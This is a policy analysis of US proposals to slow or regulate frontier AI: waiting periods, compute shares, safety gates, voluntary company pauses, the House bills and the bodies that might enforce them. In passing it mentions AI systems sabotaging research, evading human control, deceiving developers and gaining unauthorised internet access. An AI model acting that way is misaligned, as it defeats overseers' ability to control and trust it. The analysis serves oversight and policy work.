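Amodei's most specific proposal is a waiting period. For perhaps 60 to 90 days after a company finished training a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities, nobody could use that model to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially.

Amodei presents this as a way to draw a line somewhere between routine uses of AI, such as writing code to filter training data, and full recursive self-improvement. A ban like the one Representative Casar proposes has to specify where in that range the offence begins. A waiting period allows all of these uses but delays them, giving staff some weeks to study each model before using it to develop the next.

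Suppose, purely for illustration, that a company produces a new generation of models every 90 days and that the wait adds to this in full. The company would then produce fewer generations a year, as follows:

| Waiting period | Days per generation | Generations per year | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 4.1 | None |
| 14 days | 104 | 3.5 | 13% |
| 60 days | 150 | 2.4 | 40% |
| 90 days | 180 | 2.0 | 50% |

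Adding a wait of *w* days to a cycle of *c* days cuts the number of generations by *w*/(*c* + *w*), so the same wait has a larger effect as development accelerates. If AI shortened the cycle to 30 days, a 14-day wait would cut the number of generations by 32% and a 60-day wait by 67%. However fast the rest of the work became, a company with a 60-day wait could never complete more than about six generations a year. Like a speed limit, the rule would hardly affect a slow developer but would hold back a very fast one.

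The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could use the wait to keep working with the previous model, gather data, plan experiments and begin training the successor. If useful work filled 45 days of a 60-day wait, the wait would lengthen a 90-day cycle by only 15 days and cut the number of generations by 14% instead of 40%. A company might also divide a large improvement into several small ones and argue that none of them was "significantly" more capable. Or it might produce fewer generations but make each one a larger improvement, so counting generations would overstate the slowdown.

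Lifland modelled the proposal and found useful but limited delays. He generously assumed that the rule would begin in January 2027 and apply to every incremental improvement. In his model, a wait of 60 to 90 days delayed the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months. It delayed AI that could do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Lifland stresses that these estimates are very uncertain. The first delay is roughly as long as the wait itself, probably because researchers would always have an AI assistant, though it would be two or three months out of date. The delay therefore doesn't seem to accumulate with each generation of AI.

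A longer lag would do more. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, August 2026) suggests letting companies use a model for AI research only if it finished training perhaps nine months earlier. On the illustrative 90-day cycle, the research assistant would be three generations behind the company's best model. A second advantage, according to the paper, is that the lag would postpone the moment when an AI system could sabotage research or shape the next model to share its own aims.

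A wait of any length would be hard to enforce. Inspectors would have to separate research from other uses of the new model. An engineer who asks it to fix a fault in training software is arguably using it to improve the next model, but the request would look much like thousands of ordinary ones. Lawmakers would also need to decide what happens when a company sells the new model to the public during the wait, since the customers could include a rival laboratory.

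### Limits on computing power

Leicht sorts the possible rules into three types: input limits, which reduce the resources that go into AI development; safety gates, which developers must pass before going further; and speed limits, which allow only so much progress at a time. When it comes to inputs, most people have computing power in mind. Waiting periods are closest to speed limits.

A training cap like the one in the Sanders-Casar bill limits the size of a single run. Lifland and colleagues would instead control how a company divides all its computing power, with one share going to external inference (running finished models for customers) and another to safety research. Under their example shares of 70% and 25%, a company with 100,000 chips would have to use 70,000 to serve customers and 25,000 for safety work, leaving 5,000 for everything else, including research to make its models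 more capable.

It is hard to decide what counts as safety research, since a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product. Lifland and colleagues avoid the question by having auditors enforce a requirement that companies publish all the code and results from the safety share, with limited exceptions. A company would then have little reason to hide capabilities research there, because its competitors could read it. If a company did so anyway, publication would spread the advance to every developer.

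They also describe a cruder version, intended as a stopgap. The government would order companies to devote 100% of their computing power to outside customers, leaving none for training. This would temporarily pause improvements to frontier models, including unreleased ones, while existing services kept running. They think the government could impose some form of pacing immediately, with little setup, though preparation would make it cheaper and more effective.

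Leicht acknowledges that input limits are easy to measure and agree on. Mark Zuckerberg has suggested that Meta might move some of its computing power from research to inference, and David Sacks has argued along similar lines, so the idea has some appeal even to people who dislike regulation. But Leicht finds the limits "fairly easy to game". For example, a company could sell inference to a friendly firm that used it for AI research. Limits on shares also loosen as companies grow, because 5% of a company's chips becomes twice as many chips when its stock doubles. Better algorithms also get more out of each chip, so progress would speed up again unless the authority tightened the shares.

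### Speed limits and safety gates

A direct speed limit would cap how much more capable models may become in a given period. Regulators would focus more on what a company's models could do than on how it used its chips. Leicht sees this as one practical way to ban runaway self-improvement, since any company that attempted it would quickly exceed the limit. Lifland and colleagues would give capability measurements a supporting role. The government would track progress on a single scale, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and adjust the compute shares if progress was too fast.

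Even with a good measure of capability, developers can't know exactly how capable a model will be until they have trained it, so a company could break the limit by accident. The law would need to provide for that case, perhaps by requiring the company to lock the model away until the limit rose to the model's level. Companies would also have a reason to make their models do badly on the official tests.

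Safety gates let development continue only if a model is safe enough, so they don't slow it if developers pass every gate easily, and they amount to a pause if no developer can pass. Amodei, for example, favours blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match.

Lifland and colleagues think the best long-term arrangement is a gate based on estimated risk. Independent assessors would estimate the risk each company was creating, and the law would cap it, for example at an existential risk of 1% a month. This would encourage companies to choose safer methods, even ones ten times less efficient, and would let them move quickly when they had strong evidence of safety. But 1% a month is very permissive, since it compounds to about 11% over a year. Nobody can estimate this risk to within a percentage point, and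 Lifland and colleagues warn that such a subjective judgement leaves more room for government incompetence or malice.

By December, Lifland was arguing that, for now, regulators should cap the computing power that goes into AI research instead of using this approach. He and Amodei disagree about which tool to use first, and Lifland has the better argument for the near term. Auditors can already count chips, though imperfectly, whereas a gate needs assessors who can distinguish a safe model from an unsafe one, and the science of doing that is immature. But a compute cap holds back safe and dangerous work alike, so it makes more sense as a temporary measure.

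Leicht would use all three types in sequence, and Lifland and colleagues would likewise begin with simple rules and move to better ones. Leicht worries that if nobody works out the details beforehand, frightened politicians will shut a laboratory or two or order that all computing power be used to serve customers. Lifland and colleagues propose almost exactly the second measure as a stopgap. Whether this seems a blunder or a sensible first move depends mostly on whether anything better would be ready to follow it.

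### What companies have done without a law

Anthropic has begun a small version of its own proposal. For the first 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research to improve the capabilities of future models. Amodei calls this an experiment. The company also delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which could be stolen) and to improve its alignment work. Amodei says no security incident prompted the delay.

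OpenAI paused some of its work in response to problems. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* that on 18 August 2026 the company announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI wrote that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

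These episodes count against the claim that competition makes any slowdown impossible. Two leading companies held back work without waiting for their rivals to agree, OpenAI for less than two weeks in September and Anthropic for at least six weeks. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the November essay, though one morning's price is weak evidence that investors didn't mind. OpenAI's switch also suggests that companies can build the technical means to stop quickly.

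Amodei and Lifland differ on how much time the measures gain. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland estimates that the pretraining delay will push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks his model slightly understates the effect. Both can be right, because Amodei is considering how far Anthropic may fall behind its rivals, while Lifland is estimating when dangerous AI will arrive, and research at Anthropic continued during the delay. Lifland expects the 14-day wait to have a larger effect if Anthropic keeps to it as AI takes over research, delaying his two milestones by about two and four weeks.

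In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) made a simpler calculation. He assumed that six more generations would bring AI to a level Anthropic could no longer control, and that no progress would happen during the 14-day wait for each one. This gave 84 days of extra time. He considers that close to worthless from someone who thinks the danger is serious, and he believes Anthropic should stop unconditionally. Anthropic's best reply is Favaro and Clark's argument in June that stopping alone would mostly hand the lead to somebody else. But that doesn't explain why 14 days is the right length, when Amodei wants the law to require a wait at least four times as long.

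Mowshowitz also thinks Anthropic is doing too little, and he criticises its whole strategy. Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which Anthropic adopts good practices and competition for staff and customers pushes other companies to copy them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that this happens. But he points out that Anthropic is also racing towards superintelligence, which encourages others to do the same, and he considers its version of the top "woefully inadequate". Since Amodei concedes that the strategy works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead, Mowshowitz sees less reason for Anthropic to stay in the lead. Before the Hugging Face breach, however, he opposed using the tools then available to force companies to slow down, and wanted more safety work and preparation instead.

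None of the voluntary measures has tested enforcement. Anthropic chose the length of its wait and can shorten it, and OpenAI decided for itself when it was ready to resume. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, David Karpf (2026) disputes Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to bank supervisors. He argues that banks listen to their supervisors because the government can impose serious penalties, and that an evaluator invited in by Anthropic has no such power. He also notes that Amodei's concerns did not lead Anthropic to delay its stock market listing. An evaluator could still embarrass a company by telling the public that it had broken its word. But a commitment to wait would be tested most when a company had a model ready and a month left to wait, and a competitor was about to overtake it. No company has yet waited that long under such pressure.

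## What would the binding standards require of developers?

Most proposals in Washington for binding standards would require developers to look for serious dangers in their models, let outsiders check the work, and report certain failures. They would not set a pace for AI development. They differ most on whether anyone outside the company could stop a dangerous model.

Two of the most detailed texts come from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. In June 2026 they released a 269-page discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (the Great American AI Act). In July Obernolte introduced a shorter bill covering only frontier models, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists Trahan as a sponsor and in September showed the bill as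 pending in committee.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed mandatory government testing in 2025. OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law on 2 June 2026. Khan (2026) goes through the blueprint provision by provision in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress.

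| Proposal | Form | Main check on a model | Could the government stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Senate bill, 2025 | Testing programme at the Department of Energy | Yes, if the developer does not comply with the programme |
| Great American AI Act | House discussion draft, June 2026 | Licensed private auditors, twice a year | Only through a court, to enforce the act's own duties |
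| OpenAI blueprint | Company proposal, June 2026 | Federal evaluation before release | No |
| FRONTIER Act | House bill, July 2026 | Licensed private verifiers, at least every six months | Yes, by order of the Commerce Secretary |
| Anthropic draft | Leaked draft bill, October 2026 | Registered private evaluators | Only after showing a court that the risk is imminent |

Both House bills apply to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold for the pause in the Sanders-Casar bill. The heaviest duties in the Great American AI Act fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Under the FRONTIER Act, licensed verifiers check only companies that, over three years, took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. A newcomer that had spent $2 billion on a dangerous model would therefore avoid that check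 but still have to meet the bill's other duties.

### Assessing the risks

Under both House bills, a large developer must write and publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it will handle catastrophic risks. It must choose risk thresholds, assess whether each model crosses them, and use the results to decide whether to release the model or use it internally. It must then follow the framework. A violation can cost up to $1 million, and each day it continues counts as a new violation.

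The bills define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come about in one of three ways:

- The model gives help with a weapon, such as a biological one, that is not publicly available.
- It carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight.
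- It evades human control.

Neither definition mentions AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI's blueprint does, and would have companies assess their progress towards recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published in June, treats AI-accelerated AI development as one of four catastrophic risks, according to Quartz (2026). Under the House bills, a model that could do nearly all of a laboratory's research would count as a risk only if it might lead to one of the three kinds of harm. The omission is large because faster AI research is the main reason the question became urgent in 2026.

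A company that chooses its own thresholds could choose lax ones and still comply. The FRONTIER Act limits this by requiring the Commerce Department to set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days and review them every year. The June draft allows such rules but does not require them.

### Testing before use or release

The House bills leave testing mostly to the developer. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish its risk assessments and their results, though it may black out trade secrets and security details. A developer that knowingly misleads the public in these disclosures faces fines of up to $1 million a day.

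Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would have the government do the testing. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a mandatory Department of Energy programme for every developer above a compute threshold, with steep daily fines for non-compliance. The requirement applies only to deployment, which the bill's text on congress.wiki defines as giving access to a system "outside the custody of the developer". The bill therefore leaves out internal use, as does any rule that applies only at release.

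Under OpenAI's blueprint, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, would evaluate the most capable models before public release. It could recommend changes, but the developer would decide whether to release the model. If CAISI missed its legal deadline, the developer could go ahead without penalty.

Khan argues that this is not really a gate, because developers would get permission by default whenever CAISI was too overloaded to finish its work. Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead. OpenAI wants to avoid a "single institutional gatekeeper" and to keep a slow agency from holding up useful products. The time limit would partly address that concern too.

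### Independent audits

The Great American AI Act would require large developers to hire a licensed independent verification organisation, in effect a specialised auditor, twice a year. The auditor would check whether the developer had followed its framework and whether the framework was good enough.

Under the FRONTIER Act, large developers need a yearly audit of whether they kept to their frameworks. The very largest also need a licensed verifier to judge whether their safeguards are adequate, including for models that only staff use. After each verifier report, the developer has 14 days to describe its fixes, and the verifier then has seven days to give an opinion on them.

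A developer that fails to hire a verifier, or denies one access, faces fines of up to $1 million a day. But neither bill makes inadequate safeguards alone a violation, so a company could receive a damning report, answer it on time and change very little without necessarily owing a fine. It would still risk bad publicity, lawsuits and, under the FRONTIER Act, an emergency order.

Developers would pay their own auditors. The FRONTIER Act forbids payments for the yearly audit that depend on its results, and according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the Anthropic draft has a similar rule. This prevents the most obvious kind of bribe, but an auditor that wants to be rehired the next year still has a reason to be lenient.

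The FRONTIER Act discourages lenient verification by putting verifiers' licences at risk. The Commerce Department must revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier approved turn out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless the verifier had pointed out the problem and the developer ignored it. Anthropic's draft would only require evaluators to register with the department, so they would have no licence to lose.

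### Embedded evaluators

Amodei's November outline for legislation would make embedded evaluators a legal requirement. He says Anthropic has begun working with some voluntarily, after promising in September to do so. Neither House bill uses the term, but both would give auditors timely access "upon request" to unredacted records, staff and systems.

An auditor has to know what to request, but an evaluator who sits among the researchers might hear about a worrying test on the day it happens, even if nobody thinks to tell the auditor. The Great American AI Act would require CAISI to write criteria for when a large developer needs "continuous ongoing oversight", and regulators could use those criteria to place a permanent inspector inside a company.

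A law would need to settle who appoints and pays the evaluators, whom they report to, and whether the company can have one removed. Developers will worry about trade secrets, and evaluators who spend years working alongside the same company staff may come to share the staff's view of what is safe. Rotating evaluators would help with this. For enforcement, legislators could make a company that shuts out its evaluator pay the same daily fine as one that denies access to an auditor.

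### Protecting model weights

Anyone who steals a model's weights can run the model and try to remove its safeguards. Both House bills require a developer's framework to cover the security of unpublished weights, but neither requires a particular level of protection. The developer mainly has to do what its framework describes. A company that promised to limit access to 50 employees and then gave it to 500 would be in breach. If thieves got past the defences it had promised, the theft itself would not be a violation, but failing to report it would be.

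OpenAI's blueprint adds protection against insiders, which matters because an employee with legitimate access can bypass many defences. It doesn't specify a level of protection either.

### Reporting incidents

The Great American AI Act gives a developer 15 days to tell CAISI about a "critical safety incident". The FRONTIER Act allows 72 hours from the moment the developer has good reason to believe one occurred. Both acts require a report to law enforcement within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Late reports can bring fines of up to $1 million a day.

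The July bill shortens the deadline and changes what counts as an incident. Both versions cover loss of control and unauthorised access to weights. The June draft also includes any "failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures", which could mean every successful attempt to talk a model out of a refusal. The July bill instead covers actual catastrophic harm, and cases in which a model deceives its developer outside a test and the danger materially increases. This would reduce the number of trivial reports, but also of early warnings.

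OpenAI's blueprint calls for reports on incidents "involving deployed models". Read literally, that would leave out incidents involving unreleased prototypes, such as the one in OpenAI's own July breach.

Staff may know about problems that their employer doesn't report. The Great American AI Act would protect AI workers who report violations of federal law and entitle those who suffer retaliation to double back pay. The FRONTIER Act has no equivalent provision.

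### Emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary order a developer to suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Such an order would amount to a pause for a single developer. It would normally also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so the developer couldn't avoid it by renaming the product.

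The Secretary could start with a provisional order, which lasts up to 45 days and needs only a preliminary judgement. The developer would first get a chance to respond and fix the problem, unless the danger left no time. A final order needs a written finding and lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it by making a new finding each time. Every order must state the criteria for lifting it, which most proposals for a general pause do not do.

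Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. But the bill does not require developers to build the technical means to stop quickly. OpenAI has already built such a system, so legislators could reasonably ask for one.

The bill would also bar other officials, including the president, from using any other means to restrict a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could still use export controls if they were genuinely acting for other reasons.

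The June draft contains no comparable power, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* describes none. The federal attorney general, or a state attorney general who had signed up to receive reports, could ask a court for an injunction, but only to make a developer comply with the act.

### An example: help with biological weapons

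Suppose one of the largest developers has finished, but not yet released, a model that both House bills cover. In the company's own tests, the model gives serious help with making a biological weapon, and that kind of help is not publicly available.

| | Great American AI Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| When must the developer report the result? | Within 15 days to CAISI, if a safeguard failed | No immediate duty. If staff use the model, in the next quarterly risk summary |
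| When must the auditor or verifier report? | Within 7 days of deciding that its earlier approval no longer holds | Within 7 days of such a decision, or 72 hours if it finds an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Who can stop the release? | A court, if the release would break the act or the developer's own framework | The Commerce Secretary |

Under the Great American AI Act, when a company must report the result depends largely on how it ran the test. If the model gave the help despite safeguards meant to prevent it, a risk-mitigation measure arguably failed and the 15-day deadline applies. If staff tested the model before adding any safeguards, no measure failed, and the company might not have to report the result until it released the model.

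Whether the attorney general could stop the release would depend on what the company had promised. If its framework ruled out releasing such a model, the attorney general could ask a court to enforce that commitment. If the framework allowed a release with certain safeguards, and the company had them in place, the attorney general would have few grounds for stopping it. Companies therefore have a reason to promise less, because stricter commitments would make their releases easier to stop.

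Under the FRONTIER Act, a bad test result is not in itself a critical safety incident, so the 72-hour deadline for developers doesn't apply. The verifier may be the first to tell the government, and it can only do so once it learns of the result. After that, things could move quickly:

1. On day 0, the verifier decides that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk.
2. By day 3, it must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary.
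3. On day 4, say, the Secretary issues a provisional order without waiting for the developer's response, and the release stops.
4. By day 14, the developer can ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide the outcome within 30 days.
5. On day 49, the provisional order expires unless the Secretary has replaced it with a final one.

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", so nobody has to show that an attack is about to happen. This makes it harder for the company to argue that a model kept inside its laboratory presents no imminent risk. An announced release date would probably be enough to meet the definition.

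Either bill might therefore leave the government unaware for weeks that a model had crossed a risk threshold in testing. A simple remedy would be to make developers report, within 72 hours, any test result that crosses one of their own risk thresholds. This would not require a new way of measuring danger. But companies might respond by raising their thresholds, so the government would also need to limit how high they could be set.

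### Detailed rules or broad duties?

Under the House bills, whether safeguards are adequate depends on whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The argument for this very broad standard is that AI changes too quickly for a statute to list the right tests. Under the FRONTIER Act, verifiers propose their own methods and explain how they will keep them current, and the Commerce Department must revoke a verifier's licence if its methods become obsolete.

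Critics of broad duties can reply that this test barely constrains anyone. Two honest verifiers could disagree about how much medical progress would justify a one-in-a-thousand chance of a pandemic, and the developer chooses which one to hire. Rules that spell out particular tests would be more predictable and easier to enforce. The FRONTIER Act tries to combine broad duties with specific rules by leaving the details to regulations.

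However, regulations can only be as good as the measurements behind them. Khan finds that OpenAI's blueprint specifies preemption, which would override state laws, in far more detail than the measurement methods, threshold definitions and assessors that the rest depends on. There is no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement or loss of control, and the blueprint never defines "severe risk", although its evaluation and whistleblower provisions both rely on the term. Khan warns that if Congress first enacted the parts that are quick to put in place, including preemption, it could remove working state laws years before the federal replacement was ready.

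In OpenAI's defence, the blueprint would override state laws only once the federal framework was "in place", and would make evaluations mandatory only once CAISI had the expertise. But the framework could become law long before anyone could run the tests. Congress could avoid this gap by making preemption depend on the tests being ready rather than on the law passing.

Agreeing on even a single definition can take years. Khan points out that Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and that four years later there was still no settled definition of which incidents companies had to report. It therefore makes sense to write detailed rules now for things people can already check, such as deadlines, access and record-keeping, and to use broader duties for the danger itself until the science improves.

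The FRONTIER Act lets the Commerce Department raise the 10^26 threshold but not lower it. As algorithms improve, dangerous models could fall below the threshold, and only Congress could lower it to cover them.

### Licences before development or lawsuits after harm?

A licensing system would require a developer to get the government's permission before training a model. The federal charters in the Sanders-Casar bill come closest to this. The FRONTIER Act would bar a large developer from developing or operating a frontier model unless it files a yearly disclosure statement. But the statement only covers matters such as the company's owners, addresses and contacts, and the bill gives officials no power to reject it because a model is unsafe.

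Those who prefer liability would let developers build freely and make them pay for the harm they cause. Developers know their models better than any official does, and the prospect of paying damages gives them a reason to use that knowledge. Licences may also protect established companies from competition. Khan similarly worries that mandatory audits and evaluations could become a "tollbooth" for startups that reach the frontier.

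As with lawsuits under existing law, though, a judgment would come too late for the worst harms. The damages might also exceed everything the company owned, and beyond that point the threat of larger damages would not deter it further. Supporters of liability could answer that the law might require developers to carry insurance, so that insurers would examine models in advance. But insurers would need much the same evaluation methods that regulators lack, and no insurer could cover the worst cases in full.

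OpenAI's blueprint would keep companies liable for severe harms, with no blanket exemptions, but Khan notes that it does not specify the standard of care, who could sue, or whether following the rules would be a defence. The House bills would shield licensed verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophic harm but would not give developers the same protection.

Liability seems well suited to fairly common harms that money can repair. When mass deaths are possible, somebody has to be able to intervene beforehand. If an official could halt a particular model before staff or customers used it, developers wouldn't need a licence for every training run. That power would prevent much of the same harm while leaving safer projects alone.

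### Should blocking a model require a court?

According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic's draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours after finishing their assessment to tell the Commerce Department. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the government would then have to convince a court.

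Anthropic says the draft represents its June framework, which Quartz summarised as giving the government legal authority to block or delay dangerous deployments. The draft is narrower in at least one way, because its blocking power does not cover AI-accelerated AI development, the fourth risk on the June list. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it might even make dangerous releases legally harder to prevent than they are today. The revision Anthropic promised concerns the draft's wording on state laws.

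The best argument for involving a court is that officials can abuse a power to block products. They might punish a company that had criticised the government, or favour a competitor. Anthropic has reason to worry about this. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* notes that the company was fighting the Pentagon in court for blacklisting it as a supply chain risk. Under the FRONTIER Act, courts normally could not review a provisional order until a final one replaced it. A company could lose much of its lead during a 45-day suspension before any judge looked at the evidence. Even then, the judge could overturn the final order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

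The objections to requiring court approval are mainly about time and proof. Before a release nobody has been hurt, and evidence about biological weapons is highly technical and may be classified, so it could be hard to persuade a judge that the danger is imminent. If the developer publishes the model's weights while the court is deciding, no later order can get them back. Supporters can answer that judges issue temporary orders within days, or even hours, in other emergencies. But officials would still have to prove their case when they knew least about the model.

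It seems better to let the government act first. A company that has to wait a few weeks loses money and perhaps some of its lead, while releasing a model that helps someone make a biological weapon could kill many people. But there is little reason to keep judges out for 45 days. For example, Congress could let the Commerce Secretary stop a model immediately for ten days and require a judge's approval for anything longer.

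## Who would write and enforce the standards?

As of early December 2026, no American body had general authority to set safety rules for frontier AI. Lawmakers and companies have suggested options ranging from a new Cabinet department to a market of private auditors, but only some of the proposed bodies could issue rules that bind developers.

| Body | Status in early December 2026 | Could it bind developers? | Who controls it |
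|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Artificial Intelligence | Proposal in the Sanders-Casar bill | Yes, through rules, charters and approvals | A secretary who answers to the president |
| Joint Committee on AI | Slotkin's proposal | No, but it could draft laws for Congress to pass | Members of both parties and both chambers |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Already at work in the Commerce Department | No, and OpenAI's plan would not change that | The Commerce Secretary |
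| National Security Agency | Has a role under the June 2026 order | No, because the review is voluntary | The president, through the Pentagon |
| Super Intelligence Force | Trump announced it in October 2026 | No, except through powers that other agencies already hold | The president |
| Private assessors | Very few qualified firms | Only if a law attaches consequences to their findings | Their owners, under government accreditation |
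| International AI agency | Proposal | Only through states that join a treaty | Member states |
| UN scientific panel and dialogue | The UN created both in 2025 | No | The panel's experts, and UN member states for the dialogue |

### A Department of Artificial Intelligence

The Sanders-Casar bill would give nearly all the work to one new department. Roll Call reports that the department would write the rules for AI development. Companies would have to submit plans to it before development and get its final approval before releasing a system to the public. It would also monitor frontier systems at every stage and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. A company that tried to evade the pause or the ban could face what Sanders and Casar call the "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolving the company.

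A board of AI experts would give the department independent scientific and technical advice. Because the board could only advise, the department would still need its own staff who could judge whether a safety case is sound. Most people with that skill work for the companies the department would regulate. A pause might make recruitment a little easier, since some of them would have less work.

The department would have little independence from the White House. The president chooses Cabinet secretaries, with the Senate's consent, and can dismiss them at any time. A president could appoint a secretary who would approve almost everything to speed up development, or one who would hold up the charter of a company the president disliked. Congress could reduce both risks by instead creating a commission whose members serve fixed terms, though the president might still claim the right to remove them.

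Earlier agencies suggest roughly how long the department would take to open. The Department of Homeland Security was running about three months after Congress created it in November 2002, but Congress had built it mostly from 22 existing agencies. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, created in July 2010, opened a year later. Republican senators refused to confirm any director unless Congress first weakened the bureau. The bureau could not use its new powers over payday lenders and similar companies until January 2012, when President Barack Obama installed a director without the Senate's approval. The Senate did not confirm a director until July 2013.

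The consumer bureau is the better precedent for an AI department, because few existing offices do the work the department would take on. The bill's pause would continue while the department was being set up.

### Slotkin's joint committee and oversight agency

In a post on 7 December, Senator Slotkin (2026) proposed starting with a bipartisan Joint Committee on AI, drawn from both chambers of Congress, with "full power to pass laws and conduct oversight of the industry". Popli reports that Slotkin modelled the proposal on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, created in 1946.

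Slotkin seems to have in mind a joint committee that could write bills and send them to the floor of both chambers, which most joint committees today cannot do. Both chambers would still have to pass each bill, and the president would have to sign it or Congress would have to override a veto. The committee could summon executives, demand documents and hear classified evidence. It could not fine a company or stop a training run, and a 1983 Supreme Court decision bars Congress from giving a committee the power to overturn an agency's decisions.

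A single congressional committee with authority over all AI legislation could reduce delays, because such legislation now touches the work of several committees in each chamber. It could also build up a technical staff, which Congress has lacked since it closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. Leaders in both chambers could set up the committee within weeks if they agreed, but existing committee chairs would lose jurisdiction, which they rarely give up willingly.

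A joint committee would be independent of the president, but the industry might still influence it. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) quotes Representative Thomas Massie, a departing Kentucky Republican, complaining that technology executives write the laws that regulate them and fund politicians through political action committees. Massie doubts that Congress will "ever bite the hand that feeds it" and would rather rely on a president and Cabinet secretaries willing to act. His complaint about money is fair, but it also applies to presidential candidates, who need donors.

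Representatives George Whitesides and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, are launching a House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus to build support for legislation. A caucus is a voluntary group of members and cannot subpoena anyone or send a bill to the floor.

Slotkin also wants an oversight agency, according to McNamara, but her written announcements don't set out its powers, staff or budget. If the agency is to enforce rules, Congress would have to answer the same questions about appointments and expertise as it would for the Sanders-Casar department. It might do so through the joint committee, as a first step towards creating a regulator.

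### The Center for AI Standards and Innovation

CAISI has the advantage of already existing. The Commerce Department set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency that does measurement research and publishes standards but doesn't regulate. Developers including OpenAI have voluntary agreements that let CAISI test their models before release.

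OpenAI's blueprint would make CAISI the government's main institution for frontier AI. Congress would make it permanent, and its director would report to the Commerce Secretary or another senior Cabinet official. It would evaluate models, develop safety standards, certify private assessors and find ways to measure recursive self-improvement. It would also coordinate with other agencies and foreign governments. CAISI would be an influential adviser rather than a regulator, because the blueprint leaves release decisions to the developer.

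The two House bills would give the Commerce Department different roles. The Great American AI Act would formally establish CAISI by statute, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Obernolte. The FRONTIER Act goes further by giving the Commerce Secretary power to set minimum requirements and issue emergency orders. If both passed, CAISI's scientists could report their technical judgement that a model was dangerous, and the Secretary would make the legal decision about whether to stop it and answer for that decision in court.

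Khan estimates that the Great American AI Act implies funding of about $100 million a year. Khan expects computing to be a smaller problem than people and secure facilities, because testing a finished model costs far less than training it. If each expert cost an illustrative $500,000 a year in pay, benefits and support, the whole budget would cover 200 experts, with nothing left for classified computers or grants to outside assessors.

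Ordinary federal salaries top out just below $200,000, and an AI company can offer several times that. OpenAI suggests copying the hiring powers that Congress gave the CHIPS programme, which subsidises semiconductor factories, and bringing in industry researchers temporarily. Khan thinks such powers would speed up hiring without closing the pay gap. The temporary posts would also create a revolving door, since an evaluator could test a model and join its developer six months later. The blueprint proposes no cooling-off period or recusal rule.

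OpenAI proposes adding to CAISI's duties gradually. This is sensible, because the science behind each duty is immature and all of them would need the same small group of experts. CAISI also needs information from elsewhere in government. For example, the people who know most about biological weapons may hold classified data that CAISI's staff are not cleared to see, and Khan finds that there is not yet a workable way to share it. A mandatory testing programme would therefore probably take years to build, although CAISI could start testing more models almost immediately.

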